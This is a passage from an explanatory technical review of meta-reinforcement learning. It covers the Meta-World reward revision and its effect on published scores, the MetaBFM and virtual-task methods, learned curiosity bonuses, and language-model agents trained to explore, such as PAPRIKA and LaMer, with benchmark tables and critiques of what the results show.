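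McLean and colleagues add that for some tasks, an agent that maximized the V1 reward would never reach a high success rate. The benchmark scores agents by success, so the V1 reward in those tasks encoded a different goal from the one tested. With V2, a standard learning algorithm trained on one task at a time reaches a success rate of about 90% in at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

### What the change did to published comparisons

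The mix-up appeared early in individual papers. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains in an appendix that its baseline methods scored differently than they had in the original Meta-World paper because the developers had since rewritten the rewards. Other researchers compared scores across the two versions without noticing the change.

McLean and colleagues reran several methods on both. Their clearest evidence comes from the multi-task tests MT10 and MT50, in which the agent knows which task it has and faces the same tasks in training and testing. The table gives success rates in percent for three network designs, soft modularization (SM), PaCo and MOORE. The published scores all come from the paper that introduced MOORE, and the others come from the reruns.

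| Test and source of the score | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, as published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun with V1 rewards | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun with V2 rewards | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, as published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun with V1 rewards | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun with V2 rewards | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

SM's published score matches its rerun with V1 rewards, while PaCo and MOORE used V2 rewards. MOORE's published lead over SM on MT10 was 17 points, but SM is ahead by 1.7 points when both learn from V2 rewards, so the published lead came mostly from the difference in rewards.

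The result for MT50 is less certain. SM and MOORE are level in this table's reruns, but another table in the same paper, which compares the reruns with published scores, lists MOORE at 72.0 on MT50 instead of 65.3. With that score, MOORE would still lead by about 6 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. For PCGrad, a method that adjusts conflicting learning updates, the reruns reached 70.5 on MT10 against a published 90. McLean and colleagues suspect the difference is due to an early version of the benchmark that no longer exists.

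In the meta-RL tests, the effect depends on the method. On the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45, McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between MAML trained on V1, MAML trained on V2, and RL² trained on V2. RL² trained on V1 did much worse, at about the level the original Meta-World paper reported. They think this is because RL² receives the raw reward as an input at every step, and rewards as large as V1's make the network hard to train. MAML uses the rewards only to calculate its updates, and the implementation they used keeps those in a moderate range.

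This is a problem for anyone who reads the original scores as evidence about transfer. Much of RL²'s poor result came from a failure to handle large numbers rather than from poor generalization to new tasks. That failure disappeared when the rewards changed, although the held-out tasks were the same.

### Scores on the held-out tasks

McLean and colleagues trained MAML and RL² with ten random seeds. In the test, an agent gets ten episodes to adapt to a held-out task, then three scored episodes for each goal position. They plot success rates over training rather than listing them in a table, and they describe overall performance as modest. They conclude that much room for improvement remains and note that recent work with larger models has concentrated on ML1, where current methods struggle less.

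MAML's held-out success was about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 tasks. The test tasks also differ between the sets, since ML10 tests on drawers and levers and ML45 on boxes and locks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more variety in training. The researchers chose the 25 training tasks by a separate rule, taking 12 that an agent had solved in the 50-task test and 13 that it had not.

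A low score on ML45 may mean that the agent did not identify the task, or that it identified the task but could not perform it, for example by failing to turn a lock. Identifying the task is probably easier, because the rewards are dense and give partial credit for approaching the right object. An agent could therefore explore well and still score badly on all five test tasks. Running the same test with the goal's coordinates visible to the agent would give some idea of how much of the failure is due to poor control.

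### Whether anyone measured the distance

The experiments that introduced these task families did not measure how far the test rewards are from the training rewards. The MAML experiments, PEARL and the original Meta-World all predate EPIC, so they could not have used it. *Meta-World+* appeared five years after EPIC and compares V1 with V2 by their scale and by the scores of trained agents, but not by any reward distance. The documentation's "structural similarity" is the designers' judgment.

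Two recent methods, one by Zhang and Qian and the other by Kim and colleagues, calculate distances between tasks, but only between pairs of training tasks and only to train their networks. Kim and colleagues then use two-dimensional t-SNE plots to check by eye whether the embeddings of held-out tasks line up with those of the training tasks. Because t-SNE keeps near neighbors together but distorts larger distances, the plots show whether the network orders the test goals sensibly, but not how far they are from the training goals.

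The missing measurement would take little compute for most of these families, because the rewards are short formulas that a computer can evaluate at any speed or position without running the simulator. Choosing a coverage distribution is harder, since in the speed example the distance between the same two rewards can be anything from 0 to 0.80 depending on that choice. A paper could address this by reporting the distance under two or three ranges, next to the distances within its own training set.

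### The case for a narrow test

The standard tests are still fair. Meta-RL is meant to produce agents that adapt quickly to tasks from a known distribution, so a new draw from that distribution is the right test. Researchers test image classifiers the same way, on new photographs of the same kinds of thing. An agent that reaches an unfamiliar target speed within one episode has done what its designers claimed. As Kim and colleagues observe, most existing methods assume that the test distribution matches the training distribution. A method's failure when the two differ doesn't refute its designers' claims.

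A narrow family of rewards also makes fast adaptation possible. Grigsby and colleagues point out that training on a set of reward functions gives an agent an incentive to learn a narrow prior over them. A simulated cheetah that has learned that its reward has the form −|speed − target| can identify the target from a single step, while one that considered every possible reward would need far more experience. A test that penalized the agent for using this prior would penalize it for learning from its training tasks.

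Drawing test goals from the training family also has a practical advantage. When a test goal is far outside the training range, an agent may score low for many reasons, including never having learned the necessary motor skills. Within the family, the agent has already demonstrated those skills, so its score reflects how quickly it identifies the task. Meta-World uses related training tasks for a similar reason, since an agent shouldn't be expected to turn a lock if its training contained nothing like it.

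The defense holds for claims about adaptation, but not for the claim that an agent explores regardless of its goal, which these task families were not built to test. An agent can often identify the task from their dense rewards within a few steps, and their held-out goals are usually close to the training goals or combinations of them. Grigsby and colleagues describe most work in the field as focused on toy problems in which similar reward functions are easy to sample.

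## What happens when simulated agents meet rewards outside their training family?

The standard test sets mostly draw held-out goals from the same range as the training goals, but some researchers deliberately test outside that range. MetaBFM, the switchable agent by Grigsby and colleagues, must follow rewards that its supervised training left out. Task-Aware Virtual Training, by Kim and colleagues, prepares an agent for unseen tasks by generating extra ones. An older claim of much broader transfer comes from a 2020 search for curiosity algorithms. Each study defines "outside" differently, and only some measured exploration separately from the final score.

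### How MetaBFM works

An ordinary meta-RL agent learns from rewarded tasks, so it may perform poorly on a reward unlike any it trained on. A *behavior foundation model* trains without rewards. It learns a list of features for each state and, for every list of weights, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum of those features. This is the successor-features method with learned features. Given a new reward, the model fits the weights to the rewards it observes and runs the matching policy.

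Such models usually need a large set of rewarded steps in advance. MetaBFM collects these steps itself and updates its estimate of the weights after every step. It draws weights at random from those that are plausible given the rewards so far, as in Thompson sampling, instead of always using the best-fitting ones.

The policy learns to maximize a mixture of two values:

(1 − α) × Q_SF + α × Q_R

Q_SF is the return the agent expects under its estimate of the reward function. Q_R is the return it expects from another signal, (1 − β) × novelty + β × task reward. During training, α and β vary at random and the policy receives their values as inputs, so an operator can choose the agent's behavior in the test by setting α and β.

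| Mode | α | β | What the agent pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | 0 | 0 | The reward function it has estimated |
| Exploration | 1 | 0 | Novelty |
| Reward following | 1 | 1 | The task reward, as in supervised meta-RL |

The novelty signal combines a bonus for states unlike those the agent has already visited in the same trial with the agent's error in predicting the result of its previous step. The prediction error rewards the agent for going where it doesn't yet understand the dynamics. MetaBFM also learns a summary of the current dynamics from its recent steps, because a behavior foundation model trained in several environments otherwise learns an average policy that suits none of them.

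Grigsby and colleagues developed these parts in ColorGrid, a square grid in which every cell gives a different reward and the agent sees scrambled cell labels. They drew each cell's reward at random. In a 9 × 9 grid, two such reward functions have a typical correlation of only about 0.11, so a test reward is nearly unrelated to any single training reward. But the rewards have only 80 dimensions, ignoring constants, so 80 independent training rewards span every possible test reward. Supervised meta-RL needed many training rewards to generalize. The behavior foundation model adapted to new rewards without any training rewards, but only while the environment stayed the same.

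### Wind: goals in a quadrant that training left out

In Wind, an agent starts at the center of a plane and looks for a goal on a circle of radius 1, while a hidden wind pushes it in a fixed direction. Training included winds from all directions but no goals in the upper-left quarter of the circle, where the test goals were.

This split is wider than those in the two-dimensional navigation tests, where nearly every test goal lay inside a triangle of training goals. A goal in the middle of the withheld quarter is 0.77 from the nearest possible training goal and about 0.29 outside the region that weighted averages of training goals can reach. An agent heading for any training goal does not need to enter that quarter.

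The agent has to go somewhere unfamiliar in this test, but it does not have to search much. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the goal, plus 1 inside a small disk around the goal. As in two-dimensional navigation, an agent that knew this formula could work out the goal's position from three rewards.

In reward-inference mode, MetaBFM did significantly better on the withheld goals than the supervised meta-RL baseline. In reward-following mode, it nearly matched the baseline on new goals from the three training quarters. Its estimate of the reward kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although each training trial had only three episodes. This is impressive extrapolation but slow, since an agent that could use the formula would need only a few steps.

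Grigsby and colleagues plot performance over episodes but do not separately report where the agent searched. If the curves show return, the reward also makes them harder to interpret. Entering the goal disk earns about 2 points once and ends the episode, while an agent that hovers just outside can collect almost 1 point on every remaining step.

### Walker: one training reward, three unfamiliar ones

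The walker is a simulated two-legged body. Grigsby and colleagues trained it on 10,000 variations that differed in torso and foot shape, joint range, motor damping and armature (rotor inertia), and ground friction. Every variation had the same reward, for walking forward upright. The test used new bodies and six rewards, for walking, standing, running, walking backward, crouching, and walking in a crouch.

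Here "outside" refers to the behavior that a reward requires. The researchers treated standing and running as close relatives of walking, and the other three as behaviors that supervised training had not encouraged. They did not calculate a reward distance, but the formulas support their grouping. The reward for walking backward is zero for a body moving forward at 1 meter per second, half the maximum for one standing still, and the maximum for one moving backward at 1 meter per second. The crouching rewards require a torso height of 0.6 to 0.9 meters, with a margin of 0.2, while the training reward required more than 1.2 meters. An agent that repeated its trained walk would therefore receive little or no reward on any of the three.

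Supervised meta-RL did not follow these three new rewards. MetaBFM's reward inference did, and it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per trial used in training. On ordinary walking, reward inference was noticeably weaker than the supervised baseline, while reward following matched it.

The failure of supervised meta-RL is not surprising, because all 10,000 training tasks rewarded the same behavior. A policy that ignored the reward and walked would score as well as one that checked it. Similarly, an agent trained in the corridor with the reward always in cell 1 would learn to go to cell 1. The experiment therefore shows that reward-free practice can prepare an agent for new rewards, but it is a poor test of what supervised training on many rewards could achieve. Agents trained in open-ended game spaces such as XLand, which Grigsby and colleagues mention as a rare large-scale exception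 in the field, are closer to that case.

In the walker results, the better mode depends on whether the test reward resembles the training reward, which an operator may not know in advance. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that the operator would therefore need validation tasks or a rule for setting α and β during the test.

### Meta-World: new reward, familiar movement

MetaBFM achieved nearly perfect success on six single-task tests from Meta-World, each with one skill and hidden goal positions. It did about as well as supervised meta-RL on the 45 training tasks of ML45, but neither reward following nor reward inference generalized to the five held-out kinds of task, such as locking a door or closing a box. Success with reward inference stayed near zero however much randomness the researchers allowed in the estimated weights.

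They then replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. The reward at each step was 10 × max(0, 1 − d/1.2), where d is the gripper's distance to that point in meters, or 20 if the gripper was within 5 centimeters. Only reward inference improved on this test, while exploration and reward following stayed near chance.

The "unseen" reward had a new formula, but its aim and the movements it required were not new. The researchers adapted the objective from Meta-World's reaching task, which ML45 trains on because it is not among the five held-out tasks. They placed the targets near positions the gripper had visited in exploration mode, to make sure the training data had included the required movements. The reward was also dense, so it gave the agent its distance from the target at every step.

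The comparison with the held-out tasks suggests that adapting to a new reward is easier than acquiring a new skill. Reaching a point requires moving the gripper, which the agent practiced in every training environment, whereas locking a door requires contact with an object that behaves in an unfamiliar way. The evidence is limited because all the Meta-World results come from a single training run, and the researchers started that run from demonstrations by an earlier meta-RL agent to save compute.

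### Where MetaBFM's exploration came from

This is one of the few studies to examine exploration separately from success. In exploration mode, the gripper reached new parts of the workspace in each episode, while in reward-following mode it largely repeated its first attempt. Similarly, ColorGrid agents with a high α visited more of the grid, and when rewards were sparse, they could use what they found to outperform the ordinary behavior foundation model.

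The exploration came from a novelty bonus that the researchers wrote, so it isn't evidence that task rewards alone teach an agent to explore in general. Reward inference also explores by design, through its random draws of the weights. The mode that pursued only the task reward did not widen its search on ML45, but this is weak evidence against the idea that task rewards teach exploration, because Meta-World's dense rewards give an agent little reason to search.

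An agent that explores because exploring raised its training reward may stop when the reward changes. A novelty bonus avoids this problem because it gives the same incentive to explore whatever the goal. Exploration driven by the bonus should therefore carry over to any reward, but this has little to do with how unrelated that reward is to the training rewards.

### How virtual tasks extend the training range

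Kim and colleagues keep supervised training and try to widen it. Their method builds *virtual tasks* from the real ones:

1. An encoder network turns recorded steps from a task into a list of ten numbers. Training makes the distance between two tasks' lists match their bisimulation distance, which compares rewards and next states.
2. The method combines the lists of two or three training tasks, using random weights that add up to 1. The new list stands for a task that does not exist.
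3. A decoder network takes real states and actions and invents the rewards and next states that this virtual task would produce.
4. The encoder processes the invented steps, and training penalizes any difference between the resulting list and the one that the method started from. Another network learns to tell real steps from invented ones, which pushes the decoder to make them realistic.
5. The agent trains on the real and the invented steps together.

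The weights can be negative, so a virtual task can lie outside the real ones as well as between them. For M training tasks, each weight is 2p − 1/M, where the values of p are random, non-negative and add up to 1. With two training tasks, each weight ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and half of the virtual tasks lie outside the pair.

Suppose an ant trains on running east (0 degrees) and north (90 degrees). If the embedding arranges directions by angle, the virtual tasks run from −45 to 135 degrees. If it combines the rewards themselves, the tasks run only from about −18 to 108 degrees, since 1.5 times the speed east minus 0.5 times the speed north rewards running about 18 degrees south of east. So the method can extend the range of directions, but how far depends on what the networks learn.

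When the body's mass also varies, errors in the invented next states can make the agent overestimate its future reward. Kim and colleagues reduce this overestimation by mixing 10% invented next states with 90% real ones.

### How far outside the test ranges lie

The table lists the tests. In most of them, the test tasks fill a gap in the training range.

| Test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Position of test tasks |
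|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 | Between |
| Hopper and walker, multiple of normal body mass | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 | Between |
| Ant, distance of goal from start | 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 | 1.75 | Between |
| Ant, four directions | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | Between |
| Ant, two directions | 0°, 90° | 45°, 135°, 315° | One between, two beyond |
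| Meta-World reaching and pushing, inner goals | Outer part of the goal region | Central part | Between |
| Meta-World reaching and pushing, outer goals | Central part of the goal region | Outer part | Beyond |

The gap between training and test rewards can still be wide by measures of reward distance. If all speeds from 0 to 3.5 count equally and we ignore the control penalty, the reward for a target speed of 1.75 has an EPIC distance of about 0.67 from the nearest training reward, compared with less than 0.02 in PEARL's test. It is also outside the span of the training rewards, because each of them is a straight line between speeds of 0.5 and 3, and no weighted sum of straight lines can reproduce the peak at 1.75. The closest sum is about 0.32 away. But a cheetah that accelerates to a speed of 3 passes through 1.75 on the way, so the physical behavior is not new.

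The two-direction ant shows the opposite problem. All three test directions are 45 degrees from the nearest training direction, so each has an EPIC distance of 0.38 to the nearest training reward. The 45-degree direction is an equal mixture of the two training directions, while the other two require the ant to run partly south or west, which training never rewarded. The nearest-reward distance does not capture this difference, but the distance to positive combinations of the training rewards does, because it is 0 only for the 45-degree direction.

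The outer goals in the reaching test are close to the training region. The researchers divided the box of possible goals into 125 smaller boxes, trained on goals in the 27 central ones, and tested on the center points of the other 98. The farthest test goal is about 3.4 centimeters outside the training region, less than the 5-centimeter margin for success, so an agent that moved to the nearest point of the training region would pass every test.

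### Scores against the baselines

Kim and colleagues compared their method with eight others, each with five random seeds. The table shows success rates on Meta-World for their method, for RL², and for whichever of the eight scored highest on each test.

| Test | Virtual training | RL² | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, ordinary | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.02 (MAML) |
| Reaching, inner goals | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.93 ± 0.05 (Amago) |
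| Reaching, outer goals | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.14 | 0.82 ± 0.11 (VariBAD) |
| Pushing, ordinary | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 (RL²) |
| Pushing, inner goals | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.02 (Amago) |
| Pushing, outer goals | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.83 ± 0.11 (Amago) |

Virtual training never scored below the best baseline, and no single baseline did well on all six tests. Virtual training's clearest lead is on the outer reaching goals. But five of the eight baselines did at least as well on those goals as on ordinary reaching, so being outside the training range doesn't by itself make this test harder. A smaller training region may be easier to learn. On the outer pushing goals, virtual training's lead over Amago is within the spread across seeds.

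Kim and colleagues plot the running robots' returns but don't list the values. They also trained agents on the training and test tasks together as an upper bound. Virtual training came close to this bound for the cheetah's speed, the ant's goal position and the walker's mass. The two-direction ant is the only one of these tests with tasks beyond the training range. Kim and colleagues describe it as difficult for the other methods and their own method as robust there.

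To find out which task it has, the agent spends two episodes, or four in the ant-goal test, acting as if it were in one virtual task after another. It switches every 20 steps in the running tests and every 50 steps in Meta-World. PEARL instead draws one random guess per episode. Plots of the ant's path show that the new method covers more of the area around the start. The ant stayed near the start when the method switched virtual tasks every 5 steps, and went far but in few directions when it switched every 200.

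These plots show exploration separately from return, but they include only a few paths and no coverage score. They also can't show that the agent learned to explore, because the researchers specified the rule of trying one guess after another. A corridor agent following the same rule would walk toward cell 1 for a few steps, then toward cell 4, whether or not the rewards it had seen made either cell likely.

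### An earlier claim: curiosity algorithms that transfer

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) aimed for transfer between environments as different as an image-based grid and a simulated robot. They argued that meta-RL methods that transfer neural network weights had generalized only between very similar tasks, and cited a method trained with targets east of the start and tested with targets to the west. They transferred a short program instead of weights.

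The program computes an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that depends on the agent's experience and not on the task's reward. A separate program combines this bonus with the task reward, and PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trains the agent on the result. The programs consist of at most seven operations, such as small neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbor searches. Because each operation adapts to the type of its inputs, the same program works with images or joint angles.

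The search started from about 52,000 programs and tried about half of them, using 13 days of GPU time. It ran in a single grid world with no task reward, so the training objective was exploration itself, measured by the number of distinct cells the agent visited. The best program trains a network to guess the agent's action from the state that follows. It gives a high bonus when the guess from the new state differs strongly from the guess from the old one.

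The researchers then searched for the combining program in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft simulation. The best one was

r̂ = ((1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r) / (1 + i),

where i is the intrinsic reward, r the task reward, t the current step and T the length of training. At the start r̂ equals i, so the agent pursues only novelty. As training continues, the task reward counts for more.

The test domains were Lunar Lander, Acrobot (a swinging two-link arm), and two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. Programs that did well in the grid also did well in Lunar Lander and Acrobot in more than 90% of cases. For the robots, the researchers compared their 16 best programs with three published curiosity methods and with constant or random bonuses. The table gives ranges of one standard deviation around the average reward per episode.

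| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

Using only a grid world, the search therefore found programs about as good as those human researchers had designed. But each program had only two runs per robot, and no agent in the comparison received the full task reward from the start. Even with a bonus of zero, the combining formula multiplies the task reward by t/T, which weakens it early in training. The table can therefore compare bonuses with each other, but it can't show that having a bonus is better than having none.

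Alet and colleagues defined "outside" by environment, with new dynamics, new types of observation and action, and much longer training. EPIC distance is not defined between such tasks. Distance between rewards also matters less here, since the bonus never depends on the task reward. The learning procedure transfers, but every new agent starts from scratch and trains for up to 500,000 steps. An RL² agent, by contrast, carries its search strategy into a new task and has a few episodes to use it. In the new domains, the researchers scored the programs by return and did not report how widely the agents explored.

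### What followed

Later researchers extended the search from bonuses to the learning rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, a complete update rule discovered in toy environments. It was competitive with human-designed algorithms on Atari games. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that such rules still lose performance in unseen environments. Its method chooses training levels on which the current rule falls furthest short. A rule trained this way only on grid worlds did much better on Atari than Learned Policy Gradient.

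The later DiscoRL framework discovers rules by training agents on a collection of games. *GREMLIN* (2026) replaced the games with sixteen randomly generated neural environments and did not determine whether longer training could produce a competitive rule. Like Alet and colleagues, these studies define "outside" as a change in the environment and not only in the goal.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is a more direct follow-up on bonuses. Metoyer searched over bonuses for four events in a grid world: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Unlike Alet and colleagues, Metoyer selected bonuses by how well agents learned two actual tasks. Metoyer then tested the bonuses on a third task, with a key and a locked door, chosen under the rule that agents without a searched bonus had to make some progress on it but not too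 much.

In comparisons that Metoyer registered before the search, the selected bonus beat task reward alone, a standard novelty bonus and a bonus from a random search. But agents trained with the selected bonus solved the held-out task with only 4 of 20 random seeds, while agents trained with a hand-designed bonus that counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door solved it with all 20. The main measure was the average success rate during training, so these scores don't separate better exploration from faster learning.

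The bonus had carried over to a new task, but it failed when Metoyer added an action, absent during the search, that reset it without penalty. On one of the original training tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no bonus.

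## Do language models trained to explore carry the habit to different tasks?

The simulated agents learned nearly everything they knew in simulators. A language model is first trained on huge amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. That text includes guessing games, detective stories and troubleshooting guides, so the model may know something about searching for information before anyone trains it to explore. With text, researchers can also leave a whole kind of task out of training, instead of a target speed or a goal position.

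### Ten groups of text tasks

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, wrote ten groups of tasks for a training method they call PAPRIKA. Every task hides something that the agent has to find by conversing with either a program or a second language model that plays a customer, a witness or a quizmaster. The last column of the table gives the share of training tasks that the model solved before PAPRIKA training at least once in 20 attempts, or in 100 attempts for Mastermind.

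| Task group | What is hidden | How the agent probes | Turns | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A person, thing or concept | Yes-or-no questions | 20 | 84.0% |
| Guess my city | A city | Open questions | 20 | 95.8% |
| Customer service | The cause of a fault | Questions and suggested fixes | 20 | 96.0% |
| Murder mystery | The culprit | Interviews and inspections | 20 | 95.1% |
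| Wordle | A five-letter word | Guesses | 6 | 45.3% |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | Guesses | 12 | 38.9% |
| Cellular automata | A rule that updates a row of 0s and 1s | Proposed rules | 6 | 73.7% |
| Battleship | Three ships on a grid | Shots | 20 | 39.8% |
| Minesweeper | Mines on a grid | Opening cells | 20 | 46.6% |
| Bandit | The button that pays most often | Pressing buttons | 21 | 100.0% |

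The untrained model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Its own attempts became the training data, and training had two stages:

1. The model learned to imitate its successful attempts, 17,181 in all.
2. For each task, the researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen weaker one. Training on 5,260 such pairs made the better attempt more likely relative to the weaker one.

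Nobody labeled individual questions as good or bad. Informative questions tend to lead to quick solutions, so favoring quick solutions also favors informative questions.

After training on all ten groups, the model solved more new tasks in every group. Its average success rate rose by 47% in relative terms, so a rate of 30% would become about 44%. It also needed fewer turns. In one game of twenty questions, the answer was "prime numbers". The trained model found out that the topic was abstract, then mathematical, then a kind of number, and got the answer in 8 questions. The untrained model asked whether the concept was a type of rock, and failed all four attempts.

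### Leaving one group out

A new secret word in a familiar game is close to what the model practiced. To test transfer to a different kind of task, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine task groups and tested it on the tenth. They did this for six groups they consider representative, and on all six the model beat the version without this training. They show most of these results only in a plot, but describe the gain on Mastermind as minimal.

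Success rates are reported for the bandit group, in which the agent can press buttons 20 times and then has to name the best one. Each press gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a probability that differs between buttons. Training on the other nine groups raised the success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. With 400 test runs, the sampling error of each figure is about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the gain. But all 400 runs used the same scenario, a room with colored buttons.

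The trained model still did not explore well on this task. With five buttons, as in the example that Tajwar and colleagues print, an agent that presses each button four times and names the one that paid most often would be right about 76% of the time, given how the researchers drew the payoffs. The trained model did worse than this fixed schedule, which doesn't adjust to what the agent finds.

Some of the gain may also be unrelated to exploration. In the bandit group and five others, the model must put its answer between special markers, and a single formatting mistake fails the task. A bandit run has 21 replies, so if 2% of replies broke the format, about 35% of runs would fail for that reason alone. Training on successful attempts at the five other groups gives the model practice with the format, so a higher success rate on the bandit group could come from fewer formatting mistakes, better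 choices of button, or both.

The researchers also ran an older version of the bandit task, in which every press counts toward the score. Exploring can therefore lower the score, as it did in the corridor with the rewarded middle cell. With few buttons, the model trained with PAPRIKA did better than the untrained one, but the advantage disappeared as the number of buttons grew.

### Three linked attempts

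PAPRIKA rewards an agent for solving a task quickly in a single episode. LaMer, the method by Jiang and colleagues whose cross-episode discount factor appeared in the corridor example, instead gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. It then starts again from the same initial state and can see its earlier attempts and reflections. The reward from a later attempt also trains the earlier actions and reflections, so a failed attempt can earn credit if it helped the agent succeed afterwards.

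In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained separately in each environment. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. MineSweeper is played on a 6 × 6 board with three mines. Webshop is a simulated online store where the agent must find a product that fits a description. The table shows success rates in percent for LaMer and GiGPO, the strongest of four standard RL methods in the study. Both used the same number of attempts per training update.

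| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, three attempts | 12.9 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Untrained with reflection, three attempts | 12.1 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Standard RL, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| Standard RL, three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Standard RL with memory, three attempts | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

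Within three attempts, LaMer leads standard RL by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and Webshop figures.) On MineSweeper, LaMer does worse than standard RL on the first attempt, but with two more attempts it solves 54% of the boards it failed, compared with 6% for standard RL. This is the pattern one would expect from an agent that explores first.

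Part of LaMer's lead over the RL agent comes from memory. In the standard comparison, the RL agent does not see its earlier attempts, so it cannot learn from them. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same record of attempts and reflections, LaMer's lead shrank to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on MineSweeper, but grew slightly to 15 on Webshop. This comparison is fairer, although the RL agent had not been trained to use such a record.

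Gains on Sokoban are harder to attribute to exploration. The whole board is visible from the start, so the gains must come from better planning or from correcting mistakes. Results with a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also suggest a source other than exploration. LaMer led standard RL on Sokoban by 20.3% to 6.3% after three attempts, but it already led by 17.6% to 5.9% on the first, so most of that lead existed before the agent had any failure to learn from.

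Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the agent's sequences of actions varied between runs. Standard RL made the sequences much more uniform than the untrained model's, while LaMer preserved more of the variety. Variety alone is a poor sign of exploration, though, since the untrained model varied the most and solved the fewest tasks.

### Harder boards and withheld household tasks

The first transfer test made the games harder by adding boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. Both agents got worse, but LaMer stayed ahead at every level, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. Because the rules and goals did not change, this tests whether the skill carries over to harder versions of the same games.

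The second test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house with six kinds of chore. Jiang and colleagues trained on four of them, then tested on new examples of those four and on the two withheld kinds. The withheld chores were cooling an object and putting it somewhere (Cool) and putting away two objects (Pick2).

| Chore | In training | Untrained | Standard RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
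| Examine under a light | yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean and place | yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat and place | yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and place | no | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Pick up two and place | no | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

The untrained model did about equally well on the heating and cooling chores, so they are useful to compare. Standard RL gained 42 points on heating, which it practiced, and only 15 on cooling. LaMer gained 45 points on heating and 38 on cooling. Most of LaMer's improvement therefore carried over to the other chore, compared with about a third of standard RL's.

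The cause of the effect is less clear than its size. An agent that has learned to retry intelligently gets more from three attempts at an unfamiliar chore, which is a real form of adaptation. It may also have learned to search rooms more systematically or to avoid invalid actions. The results for the withheld chores include only success rates, not where the agent looked. The control that gave standard RL a memory covered Sokoban, MineSweeper and Webshop, but not the household chores.

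### Further tests in 2026

Several papers from 2026 extend training over linked episodes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports that a model trained this way improved on "completely unseen" environments, where it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and beat ordinary RL training. Matching a stronger general model is a useful measure of performance, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from better exploration.

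*MAGE* (2026) trains agents over several episodes with written reflections, and includes games against other agents. It reports strong generalization to opponents not seen in training. A new opponent changes how the environment responds to the agent's moves, so in the terms used for the corridor this is mainly a change in dynamics. It is a reasonable test of exploration because the agent has to work out what its opponent does, but it is weaker evidence about new goals.

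*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents trained only on task rewards behave in narrow and repetitive ways, which hurts them later. The paper's remedy is to alternate training that rewards completing the task with training that rewards exploring. In the test, the agent explores for a fixed number of steps and then attempts the task. The exploration reward, like MetaBFM's novelty bonus, gives the agent a reason to explore that doesn't depend on the current goal. The result for task-only training counts against the idea that varied task rewards are enough to instill a habit of exploring. It fits with LaMer's results, where ordinary RL reduced the variety of behavior and training across linked attempts preserved more of it.

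There is still little evidence on whether exploration habits carry over to different tasks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that researchers test most RL-trained language agents on tasks similar to the training tasks, so transfer to unseen environments remains an open question.

### How unrelated the withheld tasks are

PAPRIKA's task groups have no states or actions in common, so none of the reward distances applies to them directly. All the tasks consist of text, so one could treat every possible conversation as a state, but the resulting distances would be useless. Two tasks would give reward at the ends of different conversations, so the EPIC distance between almost any pair would be about 0.71, even if the tasks were the same game with different secret words.

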